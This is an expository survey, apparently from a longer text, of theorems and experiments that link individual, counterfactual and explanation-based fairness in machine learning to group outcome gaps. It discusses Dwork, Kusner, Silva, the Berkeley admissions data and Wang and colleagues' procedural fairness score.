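When two groups are far apart under the metric, individual fairness allows a large gap in their outcomes, and closing it means giving something up. Dwork and colleagues illustrate this with a minority that makes up 10% of the population. A credit-based metric divides people into a low cluster and a high cluster that are very far apart. The low cluster contains 90% of the minority and an equal number of people from the majority, who make up only 10% of their group. A lender shows the high cluster an advertisement for a better loan.

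That looks reasonable, but the metric would also allow the lender to show the low cluster a hostile message that drives customers away. The lender would lose nine-tenths of its minority customers and only a tenth of the others, while still treating similar people similarly. If a regulator demanded equal rates as well as individual fairness, the lender would have to treat nearly everyone alike, whatever their credit, because the minority would have to do as well as the majority, and so would the minority's close neighbours in the low cluster.

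Dwork and colleagues propose keeping equal rates and consistency within each group, while giving up strict consistency between groups. They call this two-step approach fair affirmative action.

First, the designer assigns each minority member a mixture of majority members as stand-ins. Similar minority members must get similar mixtures, and together the mixtures must cover the whole majority evenly. Among the assignments that meet these conditions, the designer chooses the one with the smallest average distance between people and their stand-ins. Second, the bank finds its best individually fair model for the majority alone, adjusting its losses to count the minority members each majority member represents. Each minority member then gets the average of their stand-ins' chances.

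Suppose everyone in the minority scores 0.5, while half the majority scores 0.9 and half 0.5. The bank approves each majority member with probability equal to their score, so it approves 70% of them on average. Each minority member's stand-ins are the whole majority, so each gets the majority's average chance, 70%. The approval rates are equal, and within each group the bank treats similar people similarly, but among people who score 0.5, majority members have a 50% chance of approval and minority members have 70%.

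Dwork and colleagues take each minority member's largest breach with anyone in the majority and prove that the average of these is at most the average distance between minority members and their stand-ins. In this example both averages are 0.2, so the breaches are as large as the theorem allows. Equalizing rates therefore causes small breaches when the groups are already close and large ones when they are far apart.

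One reason they give for relaxing the comparison between groups in particular is that people may know less about how members of different groups compare than about how members of the same group compare. Alternatively, they suggest changing the metric so that the strongest minority members count as similar to the strongest majority members. Supporters of affirmative action who believe that unequal resources have left some potential undeveloped could describe their view this way.

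### How much of the gap can close

Xu and Strohmer consider a developer who knows each person's model score and group, and wants to give two groups the same distribution of scores while changing the scores as little as possible, measured by squared error. When the groups are equally large, the best method is to average the two groups' scores at each percentile and give that average to the people at that percentile in both groups.

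Suppose a college predicts students' grades, and women's predictions have the same distribution as men's, but shifted up by 0.2. The correction lowers every woman's prediction by 0.1 and raises every man's by 0.1. If a woman and a man both had a prediction of 3.3, hers is now 3.2 and his is 3.4.

Xu and Strohmer prove that this correction always breaks the Lipschitz condition unless the groups' scores already had the same distribution. They assume the correction has to cover every possible score in both groups. Loosening the condition by a constant K doesn't help, because two people with the same original score are at distance 0, and K times 0 is still 0. A partial correction fails for the same reason. Adding random noise that averages out to zero also fails, because the woman's and the man's expected predictions would still differ.

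The two goals can be compatible under a weaker kind of individual fairness, in which people less than ε apart must get predictions less than δ apart, so people with identical scores can get slightly different predictions. Xu and Strohmer show that the full correction is allowed if it moves nobody by more than (δ − ε)/2, because it can then widen the gap between two people by at most twice that amount. In the example the correction is 0.1, so with ε = 0.05 the developer needs δ to be at least 0.25. If δ is only 0.15, the developer can safely make half the correction, which reduces the gap in average predictions from 0.2 to 0.1.

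The impossibility result is less damaging to affirmative action than it first appears, because it treats two people as identical if the model gave them the same score. If the score understates men's ability, a man and a woman who both had 3.3 were not equally able. Xu and Strohmer describe the conflict as one between two ideas of similarity, one comparing people's positions in the whole population and the other comparing their positions within their own groups.

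### Who decides what counts as similar

The theorems take the metric as given, and much of the disagreement among researchers is about where it should come from. Friedler and colleagues distinguish the traits a decision-maker wants to judge from the measurements it has. A college may care about grit, for instance, but have only questionnaire results. They define a fair decision as one that treats people with similar true traits similarly. Since nobody observes the true traits, proving that a model is fair requires an assumption about how those traits relate to the measurements.

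One assumption is "what you see is what you get", meaning that the measurements are accurate up to a small error. An individually fair model then also treats people with similar true traits similarly, give or take that error. The assumption is reasonable for a college that wants students with a high level of achievement at the time they apply and has good tests of it. It fails when the measurements are less accurate for one group than another. Friedler and colleagues cite research finding that verbal questions on the SAT, an American college admissions test, function differently for African-American students. If a college relies on such scores, treating applicants with similar scores similarly carries the distortion into its decisions.

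The other assumption is "we're all equal", meaning that the groups have almost the same distribution of true traits. Friedler and colleagues prove that equalising group outcomes is non-discriminatory under this assumption. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives an example that supports making it. If police are much more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime, records will show more reoffending in that group even when the true rates are equal, and few people would defend longer sentences on that basis. The assumption can also be a moral one, that differences due to circumstances outside people's control shouldn't count. But if the groups do differ in a trait that should count, equalising their outcomes disadvantages the group that does better on that trait, whose members may lose out to less skilled people.

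The implications of the earthmover theorem depend on which assumption the bank makes. If everyone in group A scores 0.7 and everyone in group B scores 0.5, and the scores are accurate, a gap of up to 20 points between the groups' outcomes is consistent with individual fairness. If the two groups are equally creditworthy, the true distance between them is 0, and any gap means the bank is treating similar people differently. The bank can't determine which assumption is right by collecting more data of the same kind.

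Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, concludes that individual and group fairness don't conflict in principle. Suppose an admissions panel decides that adversity costs applicants from group A an average of 100 points on the SAT. It can equalise admission rates, or it can use individual fairness with an adjusted metric that counts a group A applicant with 1500 as similar to a group B applicant with 1600. If the panel instead believes that the difference comes from personal choices, it can compare raw scores or choose a group measure that allows the difference, such as equal calibration. Equal calibration means, for example, that 70% of the people given a 70% chance of success do succeed, in both groups.

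| What the panel believes causes the gap | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Metric based on raw scores | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures | Metric adjusted for group | Demographic parity |

According to Binns, people see a conflict when they compare a measure from one row with a measure from the other, and many researchers still see one. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) write in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* that satisfying group fairness may unavoidably damage individual fairness. In their example, giving two groups different cutoffs on a risk score means treating people with the same score differently. That is unfair to individuals only if the same score means the same risk in both groups, which is the assumption in dispute.

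Binns is right that the label "individual" or "group" doesn't settle anything, but an individual measure and its group counterpart can still give different answers. If the groups' average scores differ by 150 points and the panel attributes 100 of them to adversity, the adjusted metric leaves a 50-point difference. An individually fair college could then admit the groups at different rates, which demographic parity would not allow. Binns discusses the two ends of a range, but most real panels would probably fall in between. He also concedes that the measures differ in practice, because equal rates are easy to check and nobody has a clear process for choosing a metric.

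Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, accepts the condition as a useful tool but denies that it can define fairness. In one of his counterexamples, a system advises a college to reject every applicant. It treats similar people similarly, yet applicants who could have succeeded have a legitimate complaint. In another, the designers of a tool that predicts reoffending raise everyone's risk score by the same amount for no reason.

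One could reply that these systems are wrong without being unfair. In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues hold that notions of fairness should be based on comparisons, and a system that rejects everyone gives nobody a worse result than anyone else. Fleisher answers that many accounts of fairness require treatment that one could justify to the person concerned, and that it would be odd to correct a rejected applicant who called the system unfair. The disagreement is partly about what "unfair" means. It matters little for group gaps, because a college that rejects everyone has no gap between groups.

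His argument about the metric matters more. He imagines one university whose model learned from past decisions to prefer white applicants, and another whose model learned to add points to black applicants' test scores. For each model, someone could construct a metric under which it treats similar people similarly. A moral judgment about which uses of race are fair separates the two models. People have to make that judgment before they can write down the metric, so they can't use the condition to work out what fairness is.

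This would not surprise Dwork and colleagues, who wanted the metric to be public and open to revision because it embodies such judgments. A condition that depends on prior judgments can still stop a bank from quietly departing from them. Yet Fleisher's argument weakens any claim that fair treatment produces equal outcomes. A designer can adjust the metric until the groups coincide, and the earthmover theorem then guarantees equal approval rates, but that guarantee follows from the designer's prior decision that the groups are equal.

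Fleisher also argues that some values have no common scale. An admissions officer may be unable to choose between a gifted musician and a gifted mathematician, even after learning that the musician's grades are slightly better. If the two had been exactly equal, the better grades would have decided the matter. He concludes that for some tasks no single number can represent how alike two people are. A designer could place such people far apart, which would leave the college free to treat them differently but would leave them without protection.

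Some researchers try to learn the metric from people's judgments about who is similar instead of writing it by hand. Fleisher warns that if the judges share a bias, adding more judges won't average it out. He recommends checking group outcomes as well, because a bias that nobody notices in single comparisons may show up there.

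## Theorems on counterfactual and explanation-based fairness

Someone has to decide which differences between people a similarity metric should count. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) base that decision on a causal model, a set of assumptions about what causes what. They call a decision about a person counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Under some causal models, this is a stronger guarantee than Dwork and colleagues' bound, because the gap between groups has to be zero. Researchers have disputed when the guarantee holds, and whether counterfactual fairness then adds anything to demographic parity.

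### Comparing people with their counterfactual selves

In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, an insurer wants to predict drivers' accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group prefer red cars too, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. A causal diagram shows this with arrows that run from causes to effects:

race → red car ← aggressive driving → accidents

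The insurer knows each driver's race and car but not how aggressively they drive.

Suppose a driver's taste for red cars is x = 2a + u, where a is 1 for members of one racial group and 0 for everyone else. The hidden cause u, aggressiveness, has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 in both groups. A driver's expected claims are $500 + $100u, and half the drivers belong to each group. An insurer that fits a regression on taste for red alone will charge $450 + $50x. The group with the stronger taste for red then pays $550 on average and the other group pays $450, although both cost the insurer $500 on average.

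An auditor can check this model for counterfactual fairness by inferring the hidden causes from the observed data, changing the driver's group and everything the group affects, and running the model again. A driver in the group that likes red, with x = 3, must have u = 1. Outside that group, his taste for red would have been 1 and he would have paid $500 instead of $600, so the model is counterfactually unfair to him even though it never used his race.

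If the insurer adds race to the regression, it will charge $500 + $100x − $200a, which equals $500 + $100u. The same driver now pays $600 whichever group he belongs to, and both groups pay $500 on average. As in Žliobaitė's salary example, the model has to use the protected attribute to stop a proxy from replacing it.

The general definition is

P(Ŷ(a) = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | x, a),

where x and a are the person's actual features and group. Ŷ(a′) is the prediction the model would make if the person's group were a′ and everything their group affects had changed to match. The definition uses probabilities because an auditor may not be able to work out the hidden causes exactly.

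This requirement can conflict with treating matched pairs alike. For example, two drivers from different groups can both have x = 2. The driver from the group that likes red has u = 0 and pays $500, while the other has u = 2 and pays $700. Kusner and colleagues accept this result because the two drivers share a taste for red for different reasons. A flat price of $500 would satisfy both definitions, but a price that rises with a driver's taste for red must violate one of them.

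The simplest way to make a model counterfactually fair is to use only inputs that a person's group does not affect. Kusner and colleagues prove that this is enough, but often no such inputs exist. To predict the first-year grades of 21,790 American law students, they could not simply use admission test scores and earlier grades, because they believed that race and sex affected both. They therefore assumed that each student had a hidden level of knowledge, estimated it from the scores and grades, and used it to make the prediction. The typical error was 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all the inputs, including race and sex. Stronger causal assumptions reduced the error to 0.918.

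People may also disagree about what the counterfactual means. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, imagine a black defendant called Bob and ask what it would mean for him to have been white. His parents or grandparents might have been white, and he might or might not have grown up in the same neighbourhood. Each version could give him a different record. Kusner and colleagues reply that changing someone's race can stand for a set of more specific changes, such as the names that researchers randomize on job applications. This defence of the concept is reasonable, but an auditor still has to choose which changes to make.

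### When counterfactual fairness implies equal rates

Suppose a counterfactually fair model approves 60% of group B. It would still have approved 60% of those people if they had belonged to group A. If the two groups have the same mix of hidden causes, group B's members would then have had the same mix of features as group A's actual members. The model must therefore approve 60% of group A too, so there is no demographic parity gap.

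The argument requires the hidden causes to have the same distribution in both groups, among the people whose rates the auditor compares. Suppose half of each group is careful with money, and a bank approves exactly the careful applicants. Everyone in group A applies, but in group B only the careful people and half the careless ones apply. If carefulness does not depend on group, the bank's rule is counterfactually fair, yet it approves 50% of group A's applicants and 67% of group B's.

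Kusner and colleagues' lemma on demographic parity, in an appendix, further requires that an analyst can calculate the hidden causes the model uses exactly from group and observed features, as the insurer can calculate u = x − 2a. Any observed features the model uses must also be independent of group once those causes are known. To see why exact calculation matters, suppose a college bases its predictions on estimates of applicants' knowledge, and its tests are less reliable for one group. That group's estimates will lie closer to the average, so fewer of its members will clear a high cutoff, even if both groups know equally much.

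### Whether it is the same as demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity imply each other. They assume that hidden causes are independent of group, partly because it would be troubling if people's inherent worthiness depended on their race. Under this assumption, they use the kind of averaging above to prove that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity.

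The proof of the other direction starts with any model that satisfies demographic parity. It treats that model's output as the hidden cause, and a new model returns this hidden cause as its prediction. The hidden cause is independent of group because the original model satisfies demographic parity, and changing someone's group does not alter the new model's prediction. So the new model is counterfactually fair, and it makes the same predictions as the original.

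In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original paper on counterfactual fairness, accepts that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in the simplest causal diagrams but rejects the converse. In one of his counterexamples, a feature has a bell-shaped distribution in each group, and the model subtracts the average of the person's group from it and divides by that group's standard deviation. The predictions have exactly the same distribution in both groups, so the model satisfies demographic parity, but it is not counterfactually fair.

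Suppose the feature is a test score that averages 60 in group A and 50 in group B, with a standard deviation of 10 in both. A member of group B who scores 70 is two standard deviations above his group's average, so the model gives him a 2. To check whether that is counterfactually fair, an auditor needs to know what he would have scored as a member of group A. If the scores people would get as members of A and as members of B are perfectly correlated, he would have scored 80, and the model would still have given him a 2. If the correlation is 0.5, he would have scored 70 on average, and the model would have given him about a 1.

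Nobody can observe this correlation, because nobody takes the test as a member of both groups. Even a perfect experiment would reveal only each group's distribution of scores. The same model could therefore be counterfactually fair in one world and unfair in another that produces identical data.

Demographic parity can imply counterfactual fairness if the analyst assumes more about the causes. For example, she might assume that belonging to group A adds the same 10 points to everyone's score. The correlation is then 1, and standardizing the scores removes exactly what group membership added. Silva argues that the implication depends on such an assumption. In his view, Rosenblatt and Witter's proof fails because they treat a mathematical construct as a real cause.

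Silva is right about the definition, because counterfactual fairness is relative to a causal model that is supposed to describe the world. Rosenblatt and Witter say that they are free to choose the causal model, and they acknowledge earlier work showing that the converse can fail when the causal model is fixed in advance. Their construction resembles Fleisher's point that someone can always find a metric under which a given model treats similar people similarly.

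They also report experiments in which two simple methods for equalizing group distributions beat three counterfactual fairness algorithms on fairness, accuracy and speed. One of the simple methods standardizes outcomes within each group, much as Silva's counterexample standardizes features. But one of the three algorithms only dropped the protected attributes, a method Kusner and colleagues had used as an unfair baseline, so the comparison with it is weak evidence about counterfactual fairness.

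Both sides agree that, in the simple case, a counterfactually fair model has no demographic parity gap. An auditor who finds a gap can therefore conclude that the model is not counterfactually fair, but finding no gap doesn't prove that it is.

Equal approvals also don't guarantee equal results later. Silva considers a business owner who is more likely to default because local customers are prejudiced. A counterfactually fair model may recommend the loan, but the prejudice will remain, and the owner may end up in debt. Silva suggests that governments or charities could share the risk, so that the owner doesn't bear most of the cost of a failure that others helped cause.

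### The Berkeley admissions case

In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44.2% of the 8,442 men who applied to its graduate programmes and 34.6% of the 4,321 women. Bickel and colleagues found in 1975 that the admission rates of men and women within individual departments did not differ significantly. Women had applied more often than men to departments that were hard to get into.

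Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, draw a diagram in which sex can affect admission both directly and through the choice of department:

sex → department → admission, and sex → admission

They prove that under these assumptions counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. The proof still holds if something unobserved, such as technical skill, affects both the choice of department and the decision. But it requires that sex share no hidden causes with either, and it doesn't account for any bias in who applied. Berkeley's admission rates for men and women differed by almost 10 points, so on this account its admissions were not counterfactually fair.

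Under that verdict, the effect of women's choices counts against the university. Kusner and colleagues had discussed a similar case and thought the gap acceptable if applicants had chosen their courses freely. They therefore proposed a path-dependent version of the definition, in which the analyst specifies the causal routes from group to decision that are unfair. If only the direct route is unfair, the auditor changes the applicant's sex but not her department. A university could satisfy this version and still admit 44% of men and 35% of women, so it no longer guarantees equal overall rates.

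The disagreement is about the composition component. Full counterfactual fairness removes any part of it that group membership causes, so the gap closes. The path-dependent version lets the analyst keep the parts she considers legitimate.

Even the narrower version is hard to check at Berkeley. Comparing men and women within a department can mislead if those who apply there differ in ways that also affect admission. Bhadane and colleagues used a weaker test that allows for such hidden differences. If sex has no direct effect on decisions, then a department would admit the same share of men as of women if everyone applied to it. So the share of all women who applied there and were admitted, plus the share of all men who applied there and were rejected, can't exceed 100%.

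The data from the six largest departments satisfied this condition and its counterparts. But unfair decisions can satisfy the condition too, especially when applicants are spread across several departments. Bhadane and colleagues conclude that the available data can't settle whether Berkeley's decisions were fair.

### Which group measure goes with counterfactual fairness

Selection into the data can break the link with demographic parity, as in the example of the careful applicants. Anthis and Veitch show that in some of these cases counterfactual fairness is tied to a different group measure. They analyse three ways in which data can make group and outcome appear related:

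- Group affects how outcomes are recorded but not the outcomes themselves, as when police arrest one group more often for the same crimes. Counterfactual fairness then coincides with demographic parity.
- Group and the true outcome both affect who appears in the data. A hospital may have laboratory results mainly for patients who are ill or well off. Counterfactual fairness then coincides with equalized odds, because group has no remaining connection with the relevant features among patients with the same illness status.
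- Group and other features both affect who appears in the data. A bank may have records only for people who chose it, partly because of their finances. Counterfactual fairness then coincides with equal calibration.

Anthis and Veitch checked these results on the Adult census records, using an invented protected attribute and introducing each kind of bias themselves. They built a counterfactually fair model by averaging, for each person, the predictions a standard model would make if the person belonged to each group. The table gives the gaps in percentage points.

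| Source of bias | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording of outcomes | under 0.1 | 9.1 | 81.6 |
| Selection by group and outcome | 13.2 | 0.2 | 22.3 |
| Selection by group and features | 14.3 | 7.9 | 0.4 |

Each time, the model nearly closed the gap that the theory predicts will close, but left others open. A bank could therefore make counterfactually fair decisions and still approve two groups at rates 13 or 14 percentage points apart, depending on how people came to be in its records.

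Testing on biased data may also explain part of the accuracy lost under counterfactual fairness. On records biased by selection on group and outcome, the counterfactually fair model was right 86.1% of the time, against 87.7% for the standard model. On records without that selection, the counterfactually fair model was more accurate, at 86.6% against 85.7%.

The results need two strong assumptions. The first is that nothing causes both group and the other variables. The second is that the link between group and outcome is what Anthis and Veitch call purely spurious, meaning that, given a person's group, only the features that group does not affect help to predict the outcome. The second assumption fails for many loan applications. If employers discriminate against group B, for example, its members may earn less and actually be less likely to repay.

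Anthis and Veitch also claim equivalence in both directions, which seems to contradict Silva. They avoid his counterexample by assuming that no causal effects cancel exactly. In his example, the effect of group on the test score and the model's correction for group cancel in the overall distribution. The assumption is sensible for a model that nobody has adjusted for group fairness. It is much less sensible when engineers train a model to meet the matching group measure, as Anthis and Veitch propose for achieving counterfactual fairness, because that training may produce such a cancellation.

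### Equal treatment as equal explanations

Another approach looks at how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions, and needs no causal model. In *Beyond Demographic Parity*, Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) define equal treatment using SHAP values, which measure these contributions. Each person has a list of SHAP values, one for each feature, and the lists must have the same distribution in every group. To test this, they train a second model to predict people's group from their SHAP values. If the second model does better than chance on new people, the first model violates equal treatment.

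Equal treatment implies demographic parity, and the proof is short. Let φ₁, …, φₙ be a person's SHAP values and c the base value. Because SHAP values add up to the prediction,

f(x) = c + φ₁ + … + φₙ.

If the lists of SHAP values have the same distribution in both groups, so does anything calculated from them, including their sum. A prediction is that sum plus a base value that is the same for everyone, so predictions also have the same distribution in both groups. A bank that applies the same cutoff to everyone will therefore approve both groups at the same rate, whatever the cutoff. Equal average scores would not guarantee this.

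The converse, that demographic parity implies equal treatment, fails because feature contributions can differ between groups and still have the same sum. In Mougan and colleagues' example, a model adds two features together. In one group, the first feature is spread evenly between −3 and −1, and the second follows a bell curve centred on 2. In the other group, the two are swapped. The sum has the same distribution in both groups, so the model satisfies demographic parity. If contributions are measured from the average over everyone, the first feature lowers the prediction by 2 on average in one group and raises it by 2 in the other. Mougan and colleagues measure them from the averages of the two underlying distributions, so the contributions differ only in the shape of their distribution, which is still enough to violate equal treatment.

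It is harder to say that this model treats anyone unfairly. Ferrara, who co-wrote the paper on equal treatment, describes in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) models that favour a group on one feature and penalize it on another, so that the biases cancel and hide distinct decision rules for each group. That can happen, and checking outcomes alone would miss it. But the model in the example applies the same rule to everyone, which is to add the two features. The explanations differ only because the groups have different feature values.

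The same thing happens with the earlier loan model, which scores applicants on income alone at 0.8 points per thousand, when men earn 55 thousand on average and women 45 thousand. With missing features filled in from the whole pool, the model passes the matched-pair test, including Wang and colleagues' version, which compares reasons. But income adds 4 points to the average man's score and subtracts 4 from the average woman's, so the model fails equal treatment, and the average scores differ by 8 points.

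A fair procedure provably guarantees equal approval rates if the bank defines a fair procedure as equal treatment, but not if it uses matched pairs. The theorem is of limited use, because its assumption already includes much of what a bank would want to conclude from it. If a model uses only one feature, that feature's SHAP value is the prediction minus a constant, so equal treatment is the same as demographic parity. With more features, equal treatment is stricter than demographic parity, so a bank whose applicants' incomes differ by group can't achieve it merely by applying the same rule to everyone.

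Mougan and colleagues present their definition as capturing the view, which they associate with Milton Friedman and Robert Nozick, that people should be treated alike whatever the outcomes. Someone who holds that view would presumably not object to the income rule. Equal treatment fits better with the idea that a model shouldn't use differences between groups at all.

Mougan and colleagues prove that checking only the SHAP value of the protected attribute is a valid fairness check for a model that adds up weighted inputs, if the inputs are independent of each other. It can fail when they are not. In their counterexample, a feature takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and the protected attribute is its square, so it is either 1 or 4. The model uses only the feature, and the protected attribute has a SHAP value of 0 for everyone. But one group has scores of −1 and 1, and the other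 has scores of −2 and 2. With a cutoff of 1.5, a bank would approve nobody in the first group and half of the second.

### Matching average explanations

Average attributions may be easier for engineers to compare than whole distributions. Yang and Howe (2024), in *Does a Fair Model Produce Fair Explanations?*, propose a training penalty on the difference between groups' attributions. They prove that in regression, where a model predicts a number, controlling either explanations or outcomes can influence the other in some circumstances. The result relies on what they call moderate assumptions and is weaker than an equivalence. They say that controlling outcomes is not guaranteed to bring the groups' explanations closer together, although it tended to in their experiments.

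The adding-up property of SHAP values shows how such a link can arise. Averaging the equation for f(x) over each group and subtracting one average from the other gives

gap in average predictions = Σⱼ (average φⱼ in group A − average φⱼ in group B).

If income contributes 3 points more to group A's average score than to group B's, and debt contributes 1 point more, the average scores differ by 4 points. Making every feature's average contribution equal in the two groups therefore removes the gap in average scores. If a penalty shrinks the differences without removing them, the gap can be no larger than the sum of the differences that remain. But if income favours group A by 3 points and debt favours group B by 3, the gap is 0, and a penalty on outcomes would leave both differences unchanged.

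This argument holds only if the attributions add up to the prediction and both groups have the same base value, and it covers only average scores. In Mougan and colleagues' example with four feature values, the feature's average contribution is 0 in both groups. A bank that compared average attributions would find nothing to correct, even though its approval rates would be 50 percentage points apart.

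## Experiments in which fairer reasoning narrowed group gaps

The theorems give conditions under which a fair procedure must bring equal outcomes, but real data seldom meet them exactly, so experiments are needed to show what usually happens. In 2025 Wang and colleagues trained neural networks to give similar people from different groups similar reasons for their scores, and the average demographic parity gap fell by about a third. How far that result extends depends on their choice of data and on how they made the unfair models used for comparison.

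### Scoring how alike the reasons are

An experiment like this needs a number for how fair a model's procedure is. Wang and colleagues proposed one in their 2026 paper and call it group procedural fairness, or GPF. An auditor calculates it in four steps:

1. Pick 50 people at random from one group and, for each, find the most similar person in the other group, using the straight-line distance between their rescaled features. Do the same starting from the other group, which makes 100 pairs.
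2. Calculate everyone's list of SHAP values.
3. Measure how far apart the two groups' sets of 100 lists are.
4. Shuffle the 200 lists into two random sets many times, and count how often the shuffled sets are at least as far apart as the real ones. That fraction is the p-value of a permutation test, and it is the GPF score.

The distance in step 3 is the maximum mean discrepancy. Its square is

(average similarity within set 1) + (average similarity within set 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets),

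where two lists have a similarity of 1 if they are identical, falling towards 0 as they move apart.

Suppose a model adds 2 points for men, subtracts 2 for women and otherwise treats everyone alike. If similarity is e to the power of minus the difference in these points, it is 1 between two men or two women and about 0.02 between a man and a woman. Ignoring the other features, the squared distance between the men's set and the women's set is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.02 = 1.96. A random shuffle puts roughly as many men as women in each set, which brings the distance close to 0. Hardly any shuffle matches the real distance, so the score is about 0. If the model ignores sex, matched people have almost the same lists, so the real sets are closer together than nearly all the shuffled ones and the score is close to 1.

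Wang and colleagues call a model procedurally unfair if its procedural fairness score is 0.05 or less. To test the score, they built models from features that barely correlate with the protected attribute. These models scored at least 0.94 on eight of nine data sets, while models that clearly favoured one group scored 0.012 or less on all nine. The score fell as they gradually raised the weight on the protected attribute in a simple model. It stayed nearly the same when they replaced SHAP with two faster attribution methods.

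The score separates very fair models from very unfair ones, but it is a crude scale for anything in between. If the two sets were independent random samples of people with the same distribution of reasons, the p-value would average 0.5. Scores near 1 are possible only because the auditor picks pairs of similar people. A model's score therefore drops to 0.05 only if the model treats the groups differently enough to outweigh the matching, which makes the cutoff lenient. The score also depends on the number of pairs, and the test missed some unfair procedures when there were few, detecting them reliably only as the number grew. A score of 0.75 doesn't mean that a model is three-quarters fair, or that it is fairer than a model that scores 0.6 on other data.

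Poorly matched pairs can also make a fair model look unfair. On German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan records, the model built from acceptable features scored only 0.525, because the auditor had to find 100 pairs among the 200 people set aside for testing. When Wang and colleagues searched all 1,000 records, the average distance within pairs fell from 2.77 to 2.33, and the same model scored 0.708. They recommend searching at least 1,000 people for matches.

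A more basic limit is that the auditor also matches people on proxies, so the score can miss bias that works through them. In Žliobaitė's salary example, comparing equally educated people would miss such bias. Strong proxies are the exception, because they leave no good matches between groups. When Wang and colleagues tested one feature at a time in the Adult census records, the test always flagged "relationship", which is "husband" or "wife" for about 11,000 people.

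Attributions can also mislead. In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) altered trained models so that several popular attribution methods no longer revealed their discriminatory use of a sensitive feature, with little change in accuracy. A high GPF score is therefore weaker evidence when the model's developer had a reason to hide something. Outcome gaps are a useful check because they don't depend on attributions.

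### Training a model to give matched people the same reasons

Engineers can't train a model directly on the GPF score. Training needs a quantity that changes smoothly as the model changes, and a p-value doesn't. SHAP is also too slow to recalculate at every step. Wang and colleagues therefore use gradients during training. A gradient measures how much the model's output would change if one feature increased slightly. The model minimises

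prediction error + α × (1/k) Σᵢ ‖e₁⁽ⁱ⁾ − e₂⁽ⁱ⁾‖₁,

where k is the number of pairs, e₁⁽ⁱ⁾ and e₂⁽ⁱ⁾ are the two gradient lists in pair i, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. If the gradients for income and debt are 0.8 and −1.0 for a man and 0.6 and −1.3 for the woman matched with him, the pair adds 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The weight α sets how much the penalty counts against accuracy, and in the main experiment it was 0.5. Every person in the training data gets a partner, and the extra work roughly doubled the average training time, from 4.2 to 8.6 seconds.

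This penalty alone doesn't stop a model from using the protected attribute. Suppose a model gives 0.8 points for each thousand of income and 5 extra points to men. The gradients for income and sex are 0.8 and 5 for everyone, so they don't differ between groups and the penalty is zero. Yet a man scores 5 points more than a woman with the same income. SHAP would reveal the bonus. If half the applicants are men, sex contributes +2.5 to a man's score and −2.5 to a woman's.

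In the experiments, the networks largely stopped using the attribute, and its SHAP values shrank to almost zero on all seven data sets. This may be because the gradients of a network that outputs a probability depend on that probability. A bonus for men would then change the gradients for every feature and indirectly trigger a penalty. But the formula doesn't guarantee this, so an engineer who uses it should still score matched people directly to see whether the model treats them alike.

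### Results on seven data sets

Wang and colleagues compared each penalised network with one of the same design trained only for accuracy, and averaged ten runs of each. Six of the data sets are real, including Adult and COMPAS, which is used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The researchers generated the last one. Each cell shows the result without the penalty, then with it. The gap is the demographic parity gap in percentage points.

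| Data set | Groups | GPF score | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | Sex | 0.013 → 0.747 | 18.0 → 15.4 | 85.1% → 84.0% |
| Bank, resampled | Marital status | 0.002 → 0.993 | 15.0 → 6.9 | 86.2% → 83.0% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Race | 0.619 → 0.982 | 23.9 → 26.1 | 68.1% → 68.3% |
| Default, resampled | Sex | 0.000 → 0.938 | 12.6 → 5.8 | 79.7% → 79.5% |
| KDD (census), resampled | Sex | 0.000 → 0.952 | 10.4 → 2.6 | 94.0% → 92.8% |
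| LSAT (law students) | Race | 0.422 → 0.808 | 20.1 → 6.3 | 89.9% → 89.5% |
| Synthetic | Invented | 0.049 → 1.000 | 33.6 → 22.2 | 88.6% → 87.2% |
| Mean | | 0.158 → 0.917 | 19.1 → 12.2 | 84.4% → 83.5% |

The gap narrowed on six of the seven, and average accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. This supports the idea that fairer reasoning brings fairer outcomes. It also fits the decomposition of a gap into treatment and composition, because most of the ordinary networks favoured the group that was already ahead, and the penalty removed that advantage.

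On COMPAS the gap grew by 2.2 points. Wang and colleagues report averages without their spread, so the change could be chance. The penalty also had little to remove, because the ordinary network had no clear preference for either racial group and its GPF score of 0.619 was already well above the GPF cutoff. Yet that network's gap was 23.9 points, much larger than the 13.2-point gap in the recorded outcomes. As the example of the two bank branches showed, a model can widen a gap without treating anyone inconsistently when the decision cutoff falls between two groups' typical scores.

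The LSAT result is harder to explain. There too, the ordinary network's use of race did not clearly favor either group, yet the penalty cut the gap from 20.1 points to 6.3. The penalty may have made the network less sensitive to differences between students in general. Most law students pass the bar exam, so a network that predicted a pass for nearly everyone would be fairly accurate and have almost no gap.

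Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, trained a model on the German Credit dataset with a similar penalty, based on matched pairs and attributions, and the equalized odds gap fell from 26 points to zero. The model may have closed the gap by approving everyone. Its F1 score, which combines the share of good risks it approved with the share of its approvals that were good risks, was 0.8235. Approving everyone would give the same score if 70% of the applicants were good risks.

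### Where the unfairness came from

Three of the data sets in the table originally had gaps in recorded outcomes below 10 points (4.8 in Bank, 3.4 in Default and 7.6 in KDD). Wang and colleagues therefore resampled people with a positive outcome in the advantaged group until each gap exceeded 10 points.

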